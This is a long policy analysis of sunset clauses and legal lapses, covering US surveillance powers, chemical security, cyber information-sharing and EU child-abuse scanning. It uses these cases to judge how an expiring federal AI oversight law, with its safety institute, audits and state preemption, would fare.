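Restore The Fourth (2026), which opposes warrantless surveillance, made this argument to members of Congress in March. It said the certification would leave plenty of time to debate reforms, while an early vote to renew would take "all leverage" from reformers. The transition clause protected the programme from a sudden stop, but it also made a lapse much easier to accept for members who wanted a renewal with reforms. The CAISI section of the June 2026 AI draft has no such clause, so a missed deadline there would cause harm immediately.

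### The attempt to use the defence bill

The Democrats' victory in both chambers in November gave the programme's defenders a new reason to hurry. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects the new Congress to want more changes. He argued that Congress should act in the "lame duck", the weeks before the new members take office, because otherwise "a very different 702" would pass in early 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

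Wyden wanted to wait for the same reason. He said he had never felt so close to real reform, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Both men expected the change of majority to affect who would write the bill. Members had two models to choose from. H.R. 8035 would have extended Section 702 unchanged, while S. 3893 would have required a warrant and reduced the range of companies that have to help.

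Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill, as Congress had done with its stopgap in December 2023. On 12 November the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organizations asked Congress not to add the renewal while the two chambers negotiated the final text. They objected that members would have no proper debate or separate vote on it.

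Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. The opponents were still objecting on 7 December, when Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026) reported that dozens of House members from both parties wanted a separate vote in which Congress could consider privacy reforms.

The defence bill was a riskier place than usual for a surveillance renewal. The House had passed its own version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), so two members could have defeated it by changing sides. The negotiated version normally attracts more support, but adding the renewal could lose votes on both the left and the right.

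### Section 215, which did not come back

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed in 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records relevant to investigations of terrorism or foreign spying. The NSA also used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which Edward Snowden's leaks revealed in 2013.

At first, the expiry date gave reformers a large victory. Section 215 was due to expire at the start of June 2015, a few weeks after a federal appeals court had ruled that the statute did not permit the bulk collection of phone records. The Senate missed the deadline, and the power lapsed for about a day. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk programme and extended the rest of Section 215 to December 2019. The deadline made Congress vote, but the leaks and the court ruling had already made the provision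 hard to renew unchanged.

A stopgap moved the next renewal deadline to 15 March 2020, and the House passed a renewal four days before that date. The Senate did not finish in time, and Section 215 lapsed along with two smaller surveillance powers. In May the Senate passed an amended bill by 80 to 16. President Trump threatened to veto it, support in the House collapsed, and the two chambers never agreed on a final text. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it did not revive Section 215.

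Section 215 had a different kind of transition clause, which let the FBI keep using the power in investigations that had begun before the deadline and for offences that had begun or taken place before it. For newer cases, the FBI had to return to the narrower pre-2001 version of the law, which covered records from transport companies, hotels, car rental firms and storage companies. The FBI could also use subpoenas and other legal tools.

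Under this arrangement, the FBI lost the power gradually as old investigations closed, and Congress never faced a second deadline. Supporters also had less to defend, because the NSA had already shut down the smaller phone records programme that replaced bulk collection. Section 702 is more likely to return because its defenders can point to a specific day in March 2027 when a large programme will lose its authority.

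A lapsed AI law could easily follow the course of Section 215. If the large developers kept publishing risk plans voluntarily for a year after their legal duties ended, many members of Congress would see little reason to reopen a difficult negotiation. The lapse could then become permanent without Congress ever voting to end the law.

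## What stops when a safety or security programme lapses

Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the June 2026 lapse because a transition clause kept existing court orders in force. Three programmes meant to protect people had less legal basis to continue after they expired. One required chemical plants to guard against terrorism, one shielded companies that warn each other about cyberattacks, and one let messaging services in the European Union scan for images of child abuse.

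### Chemical plants without inspectors

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the programme. By 2023 CISA had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts of dangerous chemicals they held. According to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*, each of these facilities had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering everything from fences to computer systems. Inspectors were supposed to check each plan every two years, and CISA could order a company to fix any problems they found.

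In July 2023, days before the programme was due to expire, the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years. The Senate was about to leave for its August recess, so supporters tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can stop by objecting. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he wanted Congress to do more to find duplicate federal programmes. The Senate could still have taken up the bill in the ordinary way, but that would have taken days of floor time. The authority expired on 28 July, and Congress has not restored it.

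Two trade associations for the chemical industry, which the programme regulated, urged Congress to keep it, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Nearly the whole House also supported the programme, but it has now been gone for more than three years.

#### What ended that day

Existing duties ended with the programme. CISA told companies in its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* that they no longer had to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans, including plans it had already approved. The agency cancelled upcoming inspections and told its roughly 100 inspectors not to process reports or answer emails about the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

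Inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month and finding security gaps on more than a third of them, according to the agency's account in HSToday. The gaps included unmonitored alarm systems, mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks. At about 160 visits a month, inspectors would have made about 6,400 more by December 2026.

CISA also stopped checking workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. It had been vetting about 9,000 new names a month, and it estimated that in the first four months of the lapse, facilities had to decide on access for about 36,000 people without that check. The law firm Williams Mullen later reported about 45,000.

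The agency's checks rarely found anyone on the watchlist. Over the life of the programme, it vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 matches, or roughly one in 38,000. At that rate, the first four months of missed checks would have included about one match. A match means only that the government had recorded some link to terrorism, though one such person with access to a store of explosive chemicals could do great harm. The vetting cost the agency about $500,000 a year.

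#### What companies could do for themselves

Fences and cameras stayed in place when the law expired. The agency had found that facilities improved their security by almost 60 per cent under the programme, and companies could choose whether to keep those improvements. The agency moved its inspectors to ChemLock, a voluntary scheme that offers free assessments, training and exercises to any facility that asks.

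Companies could not replace the watchlist checks, because only the government has access to the full list. Agency officials and every company and trade group that GAO interviewed called this the most serious loss. GAO recommended that the agency find a way to vet workers on a voluntary basis. In August 2026 the department refused, citing privacy, legal and cost problems, and said its existing voluntary services were enough.

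Those services had already shrunk. The number of chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency gave up most on-site ChemLock assessments. The government's wider staff cuts in 2025 caused this decline. The lapse did not drive the staff away by itself, since the agency still had 96 per cent of its posts in this area filled more than a year afterwards. But once the inspections had no legal basis, the agency could cut the inspectors' work without breaking a statutory duty.

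#### Damage that nobody can measure

Three years after the lapse, the agency had not assessed how it affected security. GAO tried to examine the old inspection records but found that the agency no longer kept them in a usable form. The agency had also stopped receiving new information. Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security* reports the agency's estimate that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals within four months of the lapse. The agency cannot require those facilities to identify themselves.

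GAO does not attribute any attack or theft to the lapse, which helps explain why Congress has not acted. This is weak evidence that the programme was unnecessary, because terrorist attacks on chemical plants are rare with or without inspections. If Congress revived the programme in 2027, the agency would have to identify the high-risk plants and collect workers' names again, and replace the experts who left.

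### The cyber law that keeps almost expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyberattacks. A bank that detects a new kind of attack, for example, can pass the technical details to other companies or the government with protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests. When the law lapses, companies can still share, but the protections do not cover new activity.

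The law's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates since then.

| Period | Status of the 2015 law |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| Mid-November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a stopgap extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
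| February to September 2026 | In force under another stopgap |
| October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third stopgap |

Each stopgap was part of a government funding measure, so the law has lapsed whenever Congress was late in passing one. Congress passed the latest stopgap in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

#### Rand Paul's demand

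Rand Paul now chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, which gives him more power over it than he had over the chemical programme. His objection in 2023 mattered only because the Senate's calendar was crowded. As chair, he can keep a long-term renewal from leaving the committee, and in 2025 he cancelled a meeting at which members expected to consider one.

Paul says he will support a long renewal if Congress adds his amendment barring federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry that the agency CISA tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The 2015 law shares the agency's initials but does not deal with social media posts. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two and told Roll Call that Paul "continues to be the impediment" (*Cyber information-sharing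 law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

This is a clear case of hostage-taking, since a long renewal has support from both parties and in both chambers. After more than a year, Paul still has not won his amendment, and the law's supporters still do not have a long renewal. The stopgaps make the stalemate easy to tolerate. They reach the floor in funding bills that Paul's committee does not control, so companies keep their protections without either side having to concede.

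Supporters have tried to bypass him through the annual defence bill. The House version would extend the law through 2035, the same date as in the June 2026 AI draft. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups asked Congress in November to keep the ten-year renewal.

#### Little change, but fewer newcomers

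Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share information about threats. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or sharing more, and that the fight over renewal had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy.

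Both parts of his account are plausible. A company that already shares has its lawyers' approval, the technical systems and partners who send warnings in return, so it has reasons to continue through a gap of a few weeks. A company that has never shared must first persuade its lawyers, who can reasonably ask why it should begin under a law that may expire in December.

Daniel's evidence is stronger on the effects of uncertainty than on the effects of a lapse. The protections were missing for only about six and a half weeks in the fourteen months after the original term ended, so nobody has seen what companies would do if they were gone for a year. He also mostly sees companies that had already decided to share. The business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty, but they represent companies that benefit from the protections and offered little proof that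 sharing had slowed.

Daniel noticed that the government was sending out fewer cybersecurity alerts, but he attributed this to smaller budgets and fewer staff rather than to the lapse.

Companies that shared information in October 2025 did so without the law's normal protection, and a renewal covers that period only if Congress makes it retroactive. Peters introduced a bill during the shutdown that would have made it retroactive. The stopgaps have also kept the 2015 text unchanged, although Daniel wants Congress to add AI-related threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

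### Scanning messages for child abuse in Europe

When the EU's temporary exemption for scanning private messages expired, the law became stricter. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and in December 2020 its scope widened to cover webmail and messaging apps. Some of those services had been voluntarily scanning private messages for images of child sexual abuse and signs of grooming, and the change put that scanning in conflict with the directive. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption to last until it agreed on permanent rules, and in 2024 it extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

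#### Why it expired

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked in December 2025 for two more years. The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed. The European Parliament wanted an end date of August 2027 and narrower scanning. Negotiations failed in March, and the Council's side complained that members of Parliament had "insisted on amending the scope", Agence Europe (2026) reported. On 26 March, Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

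Each side blamed the other. Four commissioners warned Parliament that the lapse would leave children vulnerable. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, replied in *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) that the Commission and the governments had refused to move "even an inch on safeguards". Opponents of scanning had little reason to fear the deadline, because a lapse would give them the stronger privacy protection they wanted.

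The exemption came back because the governments sent their text to Parliament for a second reading, where a text passes unless an absolute majority of all members, 360, votes to reject or amend it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted to keep it, so it survived. Members who stayed away in effect counted as supporters, which EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) criticised.

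Parliament did have enough votes to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The new exemption took effect on 31 July, ending a 17-week lapse, and lasts until 3 April 2028.

#### What the companies did

When the exemption expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services, according to Google. This exposed them to legal challenges from people who objected to the scanning, and lawyers described their position as a grey area, according to Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning*. A Commission spokesman welcomed neither the lapse nor the companies' decision to continue, saying that protecting children "should not be subject to autonomous business decisions by companies" (The Star, *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex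 abuse*, 2026).

Companies had behaved differently in the first gap, between December 2020 and the 2021 exemption. Facebook, then by far the largest source of reports of child abuse material, stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while some other companies continued. Reports about EU users fell by about 58 per cent, according to *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* by NCMEC, the American centre that collects these reports from online services and passes them to police.

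The 58 per cent figure describes an earlier gap in which the biggest company stopped scanning, though campaigners for scanning often cite it as a warning about 2026. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Holger Münch, the head of Germany's federal criminal police, said that reports from NCMEC had noticeably decreased, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. His agency could not yet quantify the fall, according to heise online's *Dobrindt*.

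Some of that decrease might have happened anyway. Patrick Breyer, a prominent opponent of the scanning, points out that reports had already halved since 2022 as more services encrypted their messages. In 2024, only 36 per cent of reports came from private messages, the only kind the lapse could affect. He also cites German police statistics in which 48 per cent of incoming reports described nothing criminal. The drop in reports therefore does not mean an equal loss of useful evidence, though some of the missing reports could have led police to a child who was still being abused.

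#### What the July law could not recover

Some services scan older messages as well as new ones, so they may later find part of what they missed during a lapse. But police who receive a report in August about abuse in April have lost four months in which to help the child.

A gap in scanning can also weaken later scanning. Services recognize known images by comparing them with databases of digital fingerprints. As IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* explains, those databases grow only when someone detects and verifies a new image. If a service stops looking for new material, other services will later fail to recognize images they could otherwise have blocked. The IWF, a British charity that maintains such a database, campaigns for a permanent law.

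The July law also gives companies eight months to finish consulting privacy regulators about scanning methods they were using before it took effect, if they start within a month and cooperate. Without that extra time, some might have had to stop scanning just as the exemption came back.

### How AI oversight would behave

In all three cases, the effect of the lapse depended on whether anyone could and would do the work without the law. Companies did not need a law to share threat information, and they usually got something useful in return. Chemical companies could keep their fences, but they could not consult the watchlist without the law. AI oversight includes some work that would continue after a lapse and some that would stop.

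| Part of AI oversight | Closest case | What would stop at once | What might continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Chemical plant inspections | The duty to hire an auditor and act under federal rules | Audits that customers, insurers or investors ask for |
| Incident reports | Chemical reporting duties | The duty to report, and any protection tied to it | Reports from developers that want good relations with officials |
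| Model testing | Scanning in the EU, or watchlist checks if the tests need government secrets | CAISI's statutory powers | Voluntary tests, while CAISI has money and staff |
| Whistleblower protection | The 2015 cyber law | Protection for new disclosures | Disclosures by people with other legal protection |

#### Audits

Mandatory audits would stop as abruptly as the chemical inspections did. Some developers would probably keep hiring auditors, but those developers could decide what the auditors examined and keep the findings private. The benefits of past audits would also fade faster than those of past chemical inspections. A fence that a chemical company built in 2022 still keeps people out in 2026, whereas an audit of one AI model is little help in judging the model that replaces it a few months later.

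After a programme is renewed, an auditor could study the gap by reading internal records and testing old models. That might reveal what went wrong, but it could not undo the release of a model during the gap.

#### Incident reports

Michael Daniel's experience is less reassuring about AI accident reporting than it first appears, because companies keep sharing cyber threats partly to receive warnings from others. A developer that reports its own accident to the government gets much less back and may invite bad publicity or an investigation. The developers with the worst incidents would have the strongest reason to stop reporting, so the remaining reports would make the situation look better than it was.

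This loss is easier to repair than missed inspections. When Congress renewed the law, it could require developers to report what had happened during the lapse, provided they had kept records. Some warnings would still reach officials too late for them to act.

A law without a sunset clause would not guarantee the reports either. Congress passed a separate law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but the government missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule that would bring the requirement into effect. The White House was still reviewing the rule in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

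#### Model testing

CAISI already tests models without a statute, so testing could continue after a lapse. Large developers might keep submitting models voluntarily, as Google and Meta kept scanning messages. But a developer could withdraw when a test became inconvenient. Budget cuts can also easily shrink a voluntary service, as ChemLock shows.

Some tests, like the watchlist checks, depend on information the government holds. To fully judge whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a developer needs the model's answers compared with classified information. If the government stopped offering that comparison, no private laboratory could lawfully do it instead.

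#### Preemption

If federal preemption expired, stricter rules would return and companies would have to decide whether to obey them, as happened when the EU exemption expired. The four technology companies accepted 17 weeks of legal risk, in effect betting that legislators would restore the exemption before anyone won a case against them. AI developers might make the same bet about state laws, especially if a federal renewal looked close. State laws would then fill the gap only if states enforced them quickly.

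#### Whistleblowers

The June 2026 draft reportedly sets no end date for whistleblower protection. If another bill did, a lapse would resemble that of the 2015 cyber law, because people could still lawfully report a danger but would lose protection from retaliation. The damage could be greater, though, because a large company can absorb a lawsuit over shared data, while an engineer who loses her job may lose her income and her standing in a small industry. Daniel thought that uncertainty mostly discouraged organizations that had never shared before, and most whistleblowers are likewise reporting for the first time.

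## How a short legal life affects a safety institute and the companies it oversees

An expiry date affects people's decisions long before Congress decides whether to renew the law. An engineer thinking of joining CAISI, an investor thinking of backing an audit firm and a developer deciding what to tell the government all have to consider what happens when the term ends. Under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, a third of the three-year term would pass before the first audit.

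### Four rounds of audits

The US House draft bill requires large developers to retain a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Suppose the president signed it on 1 March 2027 and everyone took all the time it allows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2027 | Commerce Department establishes CAISI under the new statute |
| 30 July 2027 | CAISI gets a director |
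| 28 August 2027 | System for reporting safety incidents opens |
| 1 March 2028 | Risk plans fall due, and the first round of audits begins |
| 1 September 2028 | Second round |
| 1 March 2029 | Third round |
| 1 September 2029 | Fourth round |
| 1 March 2030 | The law expires on the day a fifth round would begin |

If the first audits begin *s* months after enactment, there is time for (36 − *s*)/6 rounds. Starting at 12 months allows four rounds. Starting six months later would allow three, and starting a year later would allow two.

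Even if all four rounds of audits ran on schedule, some would be less useful than others. Developers' risk plans are due on the same day as the first audits, so an auditor could judge whether a new plan was adequate but could hardly check whether the company had followed it. The last round might have no follow-up, because a developer has 30 days after an audit to report the findings and its response to CAISI, and up to 14 more to tell the auditor what it has fixed. If the fourth audit ended in February 2030, both deadlines could fall after the law expired.

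A delay is likely because the auditors need licences before they can start. The director would have seven months to write the licensing rules, take public comments on them and approve applicants, but the draft sets no deadline for the rules themselves. Each applicant would have to submit a plan for testing whether developers control every kind of catastrophic risk in the draft, from help with biological weapons to models that escape human control. The unfinished cyberattack reporting rule is an extreme case, but it has already taken longer than the audit scheme would last.

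If nobody held a licence by 1 March 2028, large developers would be breaking the law because they could not hire a licensed auditor. The draft has no exception for this, though the Attorney General would be unlikely to sue them.

CAISI could save time by having its existing staff draft the rules before the new director arrived. Oversight would also continue between the four rounds of audits, because auditors would have seven days to warn CAISI when new information undermined an earlier finding, and the director could order extra audits after a serious incident.

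Congress would still have little evidence when it considered renewal. The director's first annual report, due on 1 January 2028, would come before any audits. The second could cover two rounds of them, and the third would arrive two months before the renewal deadline.

### Auditors, engineers and secrets

Suppose an audit firm must spend $8 million to hire specialists, build secure computer systems and win a licence before it can earn anything. If the law expired after four rounds of half-yearly audits, the firm would need to recover $2 million per round, compared with $400,000 per round over ten years. It would have few customers, because the duty to be audited covers only the largest developers. Established accounting or security companies could move their staff to other work if the law expired, so a short term would favour them over new firms that specialize in AI.

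Auditors would also worry about lawsuits after the deadline. The draft protects a licensed auditor from almost all claims if a model it audited later causes a catastrophe, but the section containing that protection expires. The draft does not say whether immunity for past audits survives, so an auditor that approved a model in 2029 could not be sure it was protected if the model caused a disaster in 2031. The auditor's insurer would probably charge for that risk from the first year. The duty to keep audit records for five years is in the same section, so it would end before any records had been kept that long.

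CAISI would face a similar problem in hiring. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The centre's $10 million appropriation would therefore pay for at most 28 people, and the $100 million a year in the draft would pay for 285. An engineer who joined at the start of 2028 would have 26 months before the statute expired. Many engineers change jobs that often, so CAISI could still attract people who wanted to work in government for a short time. It would struggle more to recruit managers and senior scientists who would have to leave a secure career elsewhere.

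The draft would let CAISI pay its experts up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000, but this power would expire with the centre's statute. A separate amendment would remove the limit of 15 on the number of experts the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can hire under a special authority. That amendment appears to have no end date, so NIST might be able to keep some of CAISI's staff after the statute expires.

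The centre could sign contracts lasting several years, because its appropriations would stay available until it spent them. It could also keep the fees it collected from auditors and developers without waiting for Congress to appropriate them each year. But once the statute expired, no director would have legal authority to spend the fees.

A short term also gives the government less value from the tests it builds. IFP expects much of the engineering work to come early, because a set of tests can run for years before it needs a major update. If CAISI closed after three years, the government would have paid for the most expensive years and lost the cheaper ones that followed. The same is true of secure rooms and computers for classified work, which take time to build and approve, although another agency could take them over.

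Developers would have to give their auditors access to records and systems, but CAISI would still rely on companies to volunteer much of its information. A company that found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model might tell CAISI in 2028, when the law barred regulators from using that information against it. In late 2029 its lawyers would have reason to advise waiting, because that protection would soon end. CAISI could therefore lose information in its final months even if Congress later renewed the law.

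### Wind turbines and an expiring tax credit

The US tax credit for wind power shows how an approaching expiry date changes investment. Congress created it in 1992 to pay the owners of new wind farms for each unit of electricity the farms produced in their first ten years. For two decades, a turbine qualified only if it started running before a set date. Congress let that date pass four times and extended it afterwards each time. The American Wind Energy Association, the industry's trade group, recorded a steep fall in new capacity after each expiry.

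| Credit expired | Congress restored it | Fall in new capacity the following year |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | December 1999 | 93 per cent in 2000 |
| December 2001 | March 2002 | 73 per cent in 2002 |
| December 2003 | October 2004 | 77 per cent in 2004 |
| December 2012 | 2 January 2013 | 92 per cent in 2013 |

Developers rushed to finish before the deadlines. They installed about 1,700 megawatts in 2001, up from less than 100 the year before. In 2012 they installed about 13,100 megawatts, nearly twice the 2011 total, including more than 8,000 in the last three months.

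The falls in wind installations in 2000 and 2013 are the most useful for judging a sunset clause, because the credit was available for almost all of both years. Wind farms take many months to plan and finance, and developers had started few new projects while they doubted that the credit would continue. By the time Congress renewed it, it was too late to make up for the missing projects in those years.

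Merrill Jones Barradale argued in the journal *Energy Policy* in 2010 that uncertainty over the tax credit hurt investment in wind power more than losing the credit did. Wind developers normally sell their power to utilities under long contracts, and a fair price depends on whether the project will receive the credit. When the two sides didn't know, they put off signing. An AI developer and an auditor would have the same trouble agreeing on a contract that ran past the law's expiry date.

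Some of the boom and bust was only a change in timing. New capacity in 2012 and 2013 averaged about 7,100 megawatts a year, slightly more than in 2011, so the deadline seems to have led companies to build many turbines in 2012 instead of 2013. Delay would do more harm in AI oversight, because a developer might release a model in the meantime, and an audit a year later could not influence that decision.

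Wind investors were also protected if Congress never renewed the law, because a running turbine earned the credit for ten years. An auditor who won a licence in 2028, by contrast, would have no guaranteed business after March 2030. An expiring AI law would therefore probably not produce a rush of investment before the deadline, and investment could start falling in the second year.

Developers would have the opposite incentive to wind investors, because the law would cost them money instead of paying them. Near the end of the term, a developer might delay an expensive change to its safety procedures, hoping the requirement would lapse.

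### When state laws come back

Under the draft, no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The Supreme Court's decision in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) supports the view that states could resume enforcing their old laws once the ban expired. In that case, federal bankruptcy law had suspended a Louisiana law on insolvent debtors, and the state law came back into force when Congress repealed the federal one.

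It is less clear whether a state could use the three years to pass a law that would take effect the day after the ban ended. Such a law would regulate nobody during the ban, but a court might decide that passing it counted as "establishing" it. A cautious state would wait until the ban ended to pass its law, and until it did, companies would not know what rules were coming.

It is also unclear which laws would come back, because nobody knows exactly which ones the draft would displace. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, which would mean the draft almost certainly overrides more than the three frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. His list also includes a Texas law that bans developing AI systems to produce child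 sexual abuse material, and Colorado's replacement for its law on algorithmic bias. Some state laws on chatbots and children might be overridden too, if companies could obey them only by changing how they train their models. Lawsuits over these questions could easily take up much of the three years.

A sensible company would prepare for both renewal and expiry. If Congress renewed the law, the company would need its federal risk plan, its licensed auditor and its reporting arrangements. If the law expired, the company would need to comply with several state laws, perhaps the next day.

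For existing laws, much of this preparation would take little extra work. The draft copies parts of its transparency section almost word for word from California's law, so a company could write one risk plan to satisfy both. Cato expects technology companies to treat one state's law as a national standard anyway. The Illinois audit requirement would also give auditors some business after a federal lapse. But Bullock points out that the Illinois law relies on general phrases such as "best practices" and gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules, so an audit firm that had met CAISI's stricter standards might lose customers to a more lenient competitor.

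Companies would find it harder to prepare for laws that states have not yet passed. Bullock objects to the preemption mainly because it would block laws that states would otherwise adopt in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI risks become more obvious. If the preemption expired, states could adopt several years' worth of postponed laws at once. Companies that wanted to avoid this would have good reason to lobby for renewal, while those that expected renewal might do little to prepare.

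### Institutes without a statute

CAISI's history shows that an institute can be unstable even without an expiry date. It has never had a founding statute, and officials have repeatedly changed its name, leaders and work without asking Congress.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025 and redirected it towards national security and foreign AI. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre in March, including spreading American AI at home, promoting it abroad and tracking competition with China. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

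Its leadership changed even faster. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director became acting director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre had lost other staff and stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

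Critics told the Associated Press that White House control could lead officials to soften or hide findings that technology companies disliked. Others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. An institute that depends on the president's support could quickly gain or lose both.

The centre's funding is also uncertain. The $15 million often given as its 2026 budget combines a $10 million appropriation with part of a temporary loan from a government technology fund, according to IFP. Gates and Szakal (2026) told NIST's advisers in *NIST Budget Update* that the administration had asked Congress to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes overall. IFP says the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the president's AI Action Plan, which do not include licensing auditors.

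Shutdowns and stopgap funding add to the uncertainty, and a permanent statute would not prevent them. NIST had no new appropriation during the 43-day shutdown of October and November 2025, which probably interrupted much of CAISI's work. The shorter funding lapses of early 2026 did not affect the centre because Congress had already passed NIST's budget for the year. In November, with agencies running on another stopgap, the Associated Press still put the centre's funding at $10 million a year.

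The UK AI Security Institute has also operated without a founding statute, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In 2024 ministers promised a law to make it an independent body. In February 2025, with no such law in place, they renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security.

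| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Commerce Department office with no founding statute | Part of a government department, with no founding statute |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Staff | At most about 28 technical staff on its appropriation, at IFP's estimated cost | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Leadership in 2026 | Two directors left in four months, then an acting director | No comparable turnover reported |

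The British institute has no more legal protection than CAISI but has done better, mainly because ministers have funded it generously. Its size makes it harder to dismantle quietly, but a future government could still cut it without passing a law.

A permanent statute modelled on the June draft would have prevented some of CAISI's troubles. The draft fixes the centre's name, so the administration would have needed Congress to change it formally. It also requires annual reports to Congress and public summaries of audit findings, which would have made it harder to stop publishing without explanation. But the draft lets the commerce secretary choose the director, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so even without a sunset clause it would not have protected the director who lost the job in April.

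## Whether renewal deadlines produce real review

Legislators must vote to keep a law that has an expiry date, but they can renew it without anyone finding out how it has worked. Supporters of expiring AI laws expect both a vote and a review. American states have put expiry dates on their own agencies since 1976, so they have the longest record to judge by.

### Few agencies close, but many change

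By 1982, 36 states had adopted sunset laws. Richard Kearney found in 1990 that 12 of them had repealed or suspended theirs (cited in Daniels, *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, 1994). A 2001 survey of 45 states found that half of the adopters had abandoned theirs (Center for Effective Government, *Sunset Commissions*, 2006). *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) counts more adopters and fewer repeals, partly because it includes states that put end dates only in selected laws.

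| Count | States that had ever adopted a sunset law | States that had dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Kearney (1990) | 36 | 12 |
| Survey of 45 states (2001) | 32 | 16 |
| Baugus and Bose (2015) | 47 | 5 |

State legislatures closed 271 boards and agencies in the first six years, but the total had reached only 325 by January 1989. Closures fell from about 45 a year to about eight. Any differences between the two surveys behind these totals are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Legislators probably closed the most obviously useless bodies first. Closures also did not always shrink government. Florida closed 90 agencies after 1978 but created 104.

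Baugus and Bose examined 505 later reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21 per cent. Ohio accounts for 79 of those, because it reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees. The share falls to 11 per cent without Ohio, and to 7 per cent without Ohio and Texas. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware carried out 48 reviews between them and did not end any of the boards or laws they reviewed.

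Reviews can do much more than close agencies. After a 2002 review, Maryland abolished its separate board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, because there were too few of them to support it, and gave the work to a committee under the state's nursing board. In a sample of 15 reviews that Baugus and Bose call unscientific, seven ended in renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five in renewal without any, and two in closure. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but it suggests that reviewers ask for changes far more often than they end an agency.

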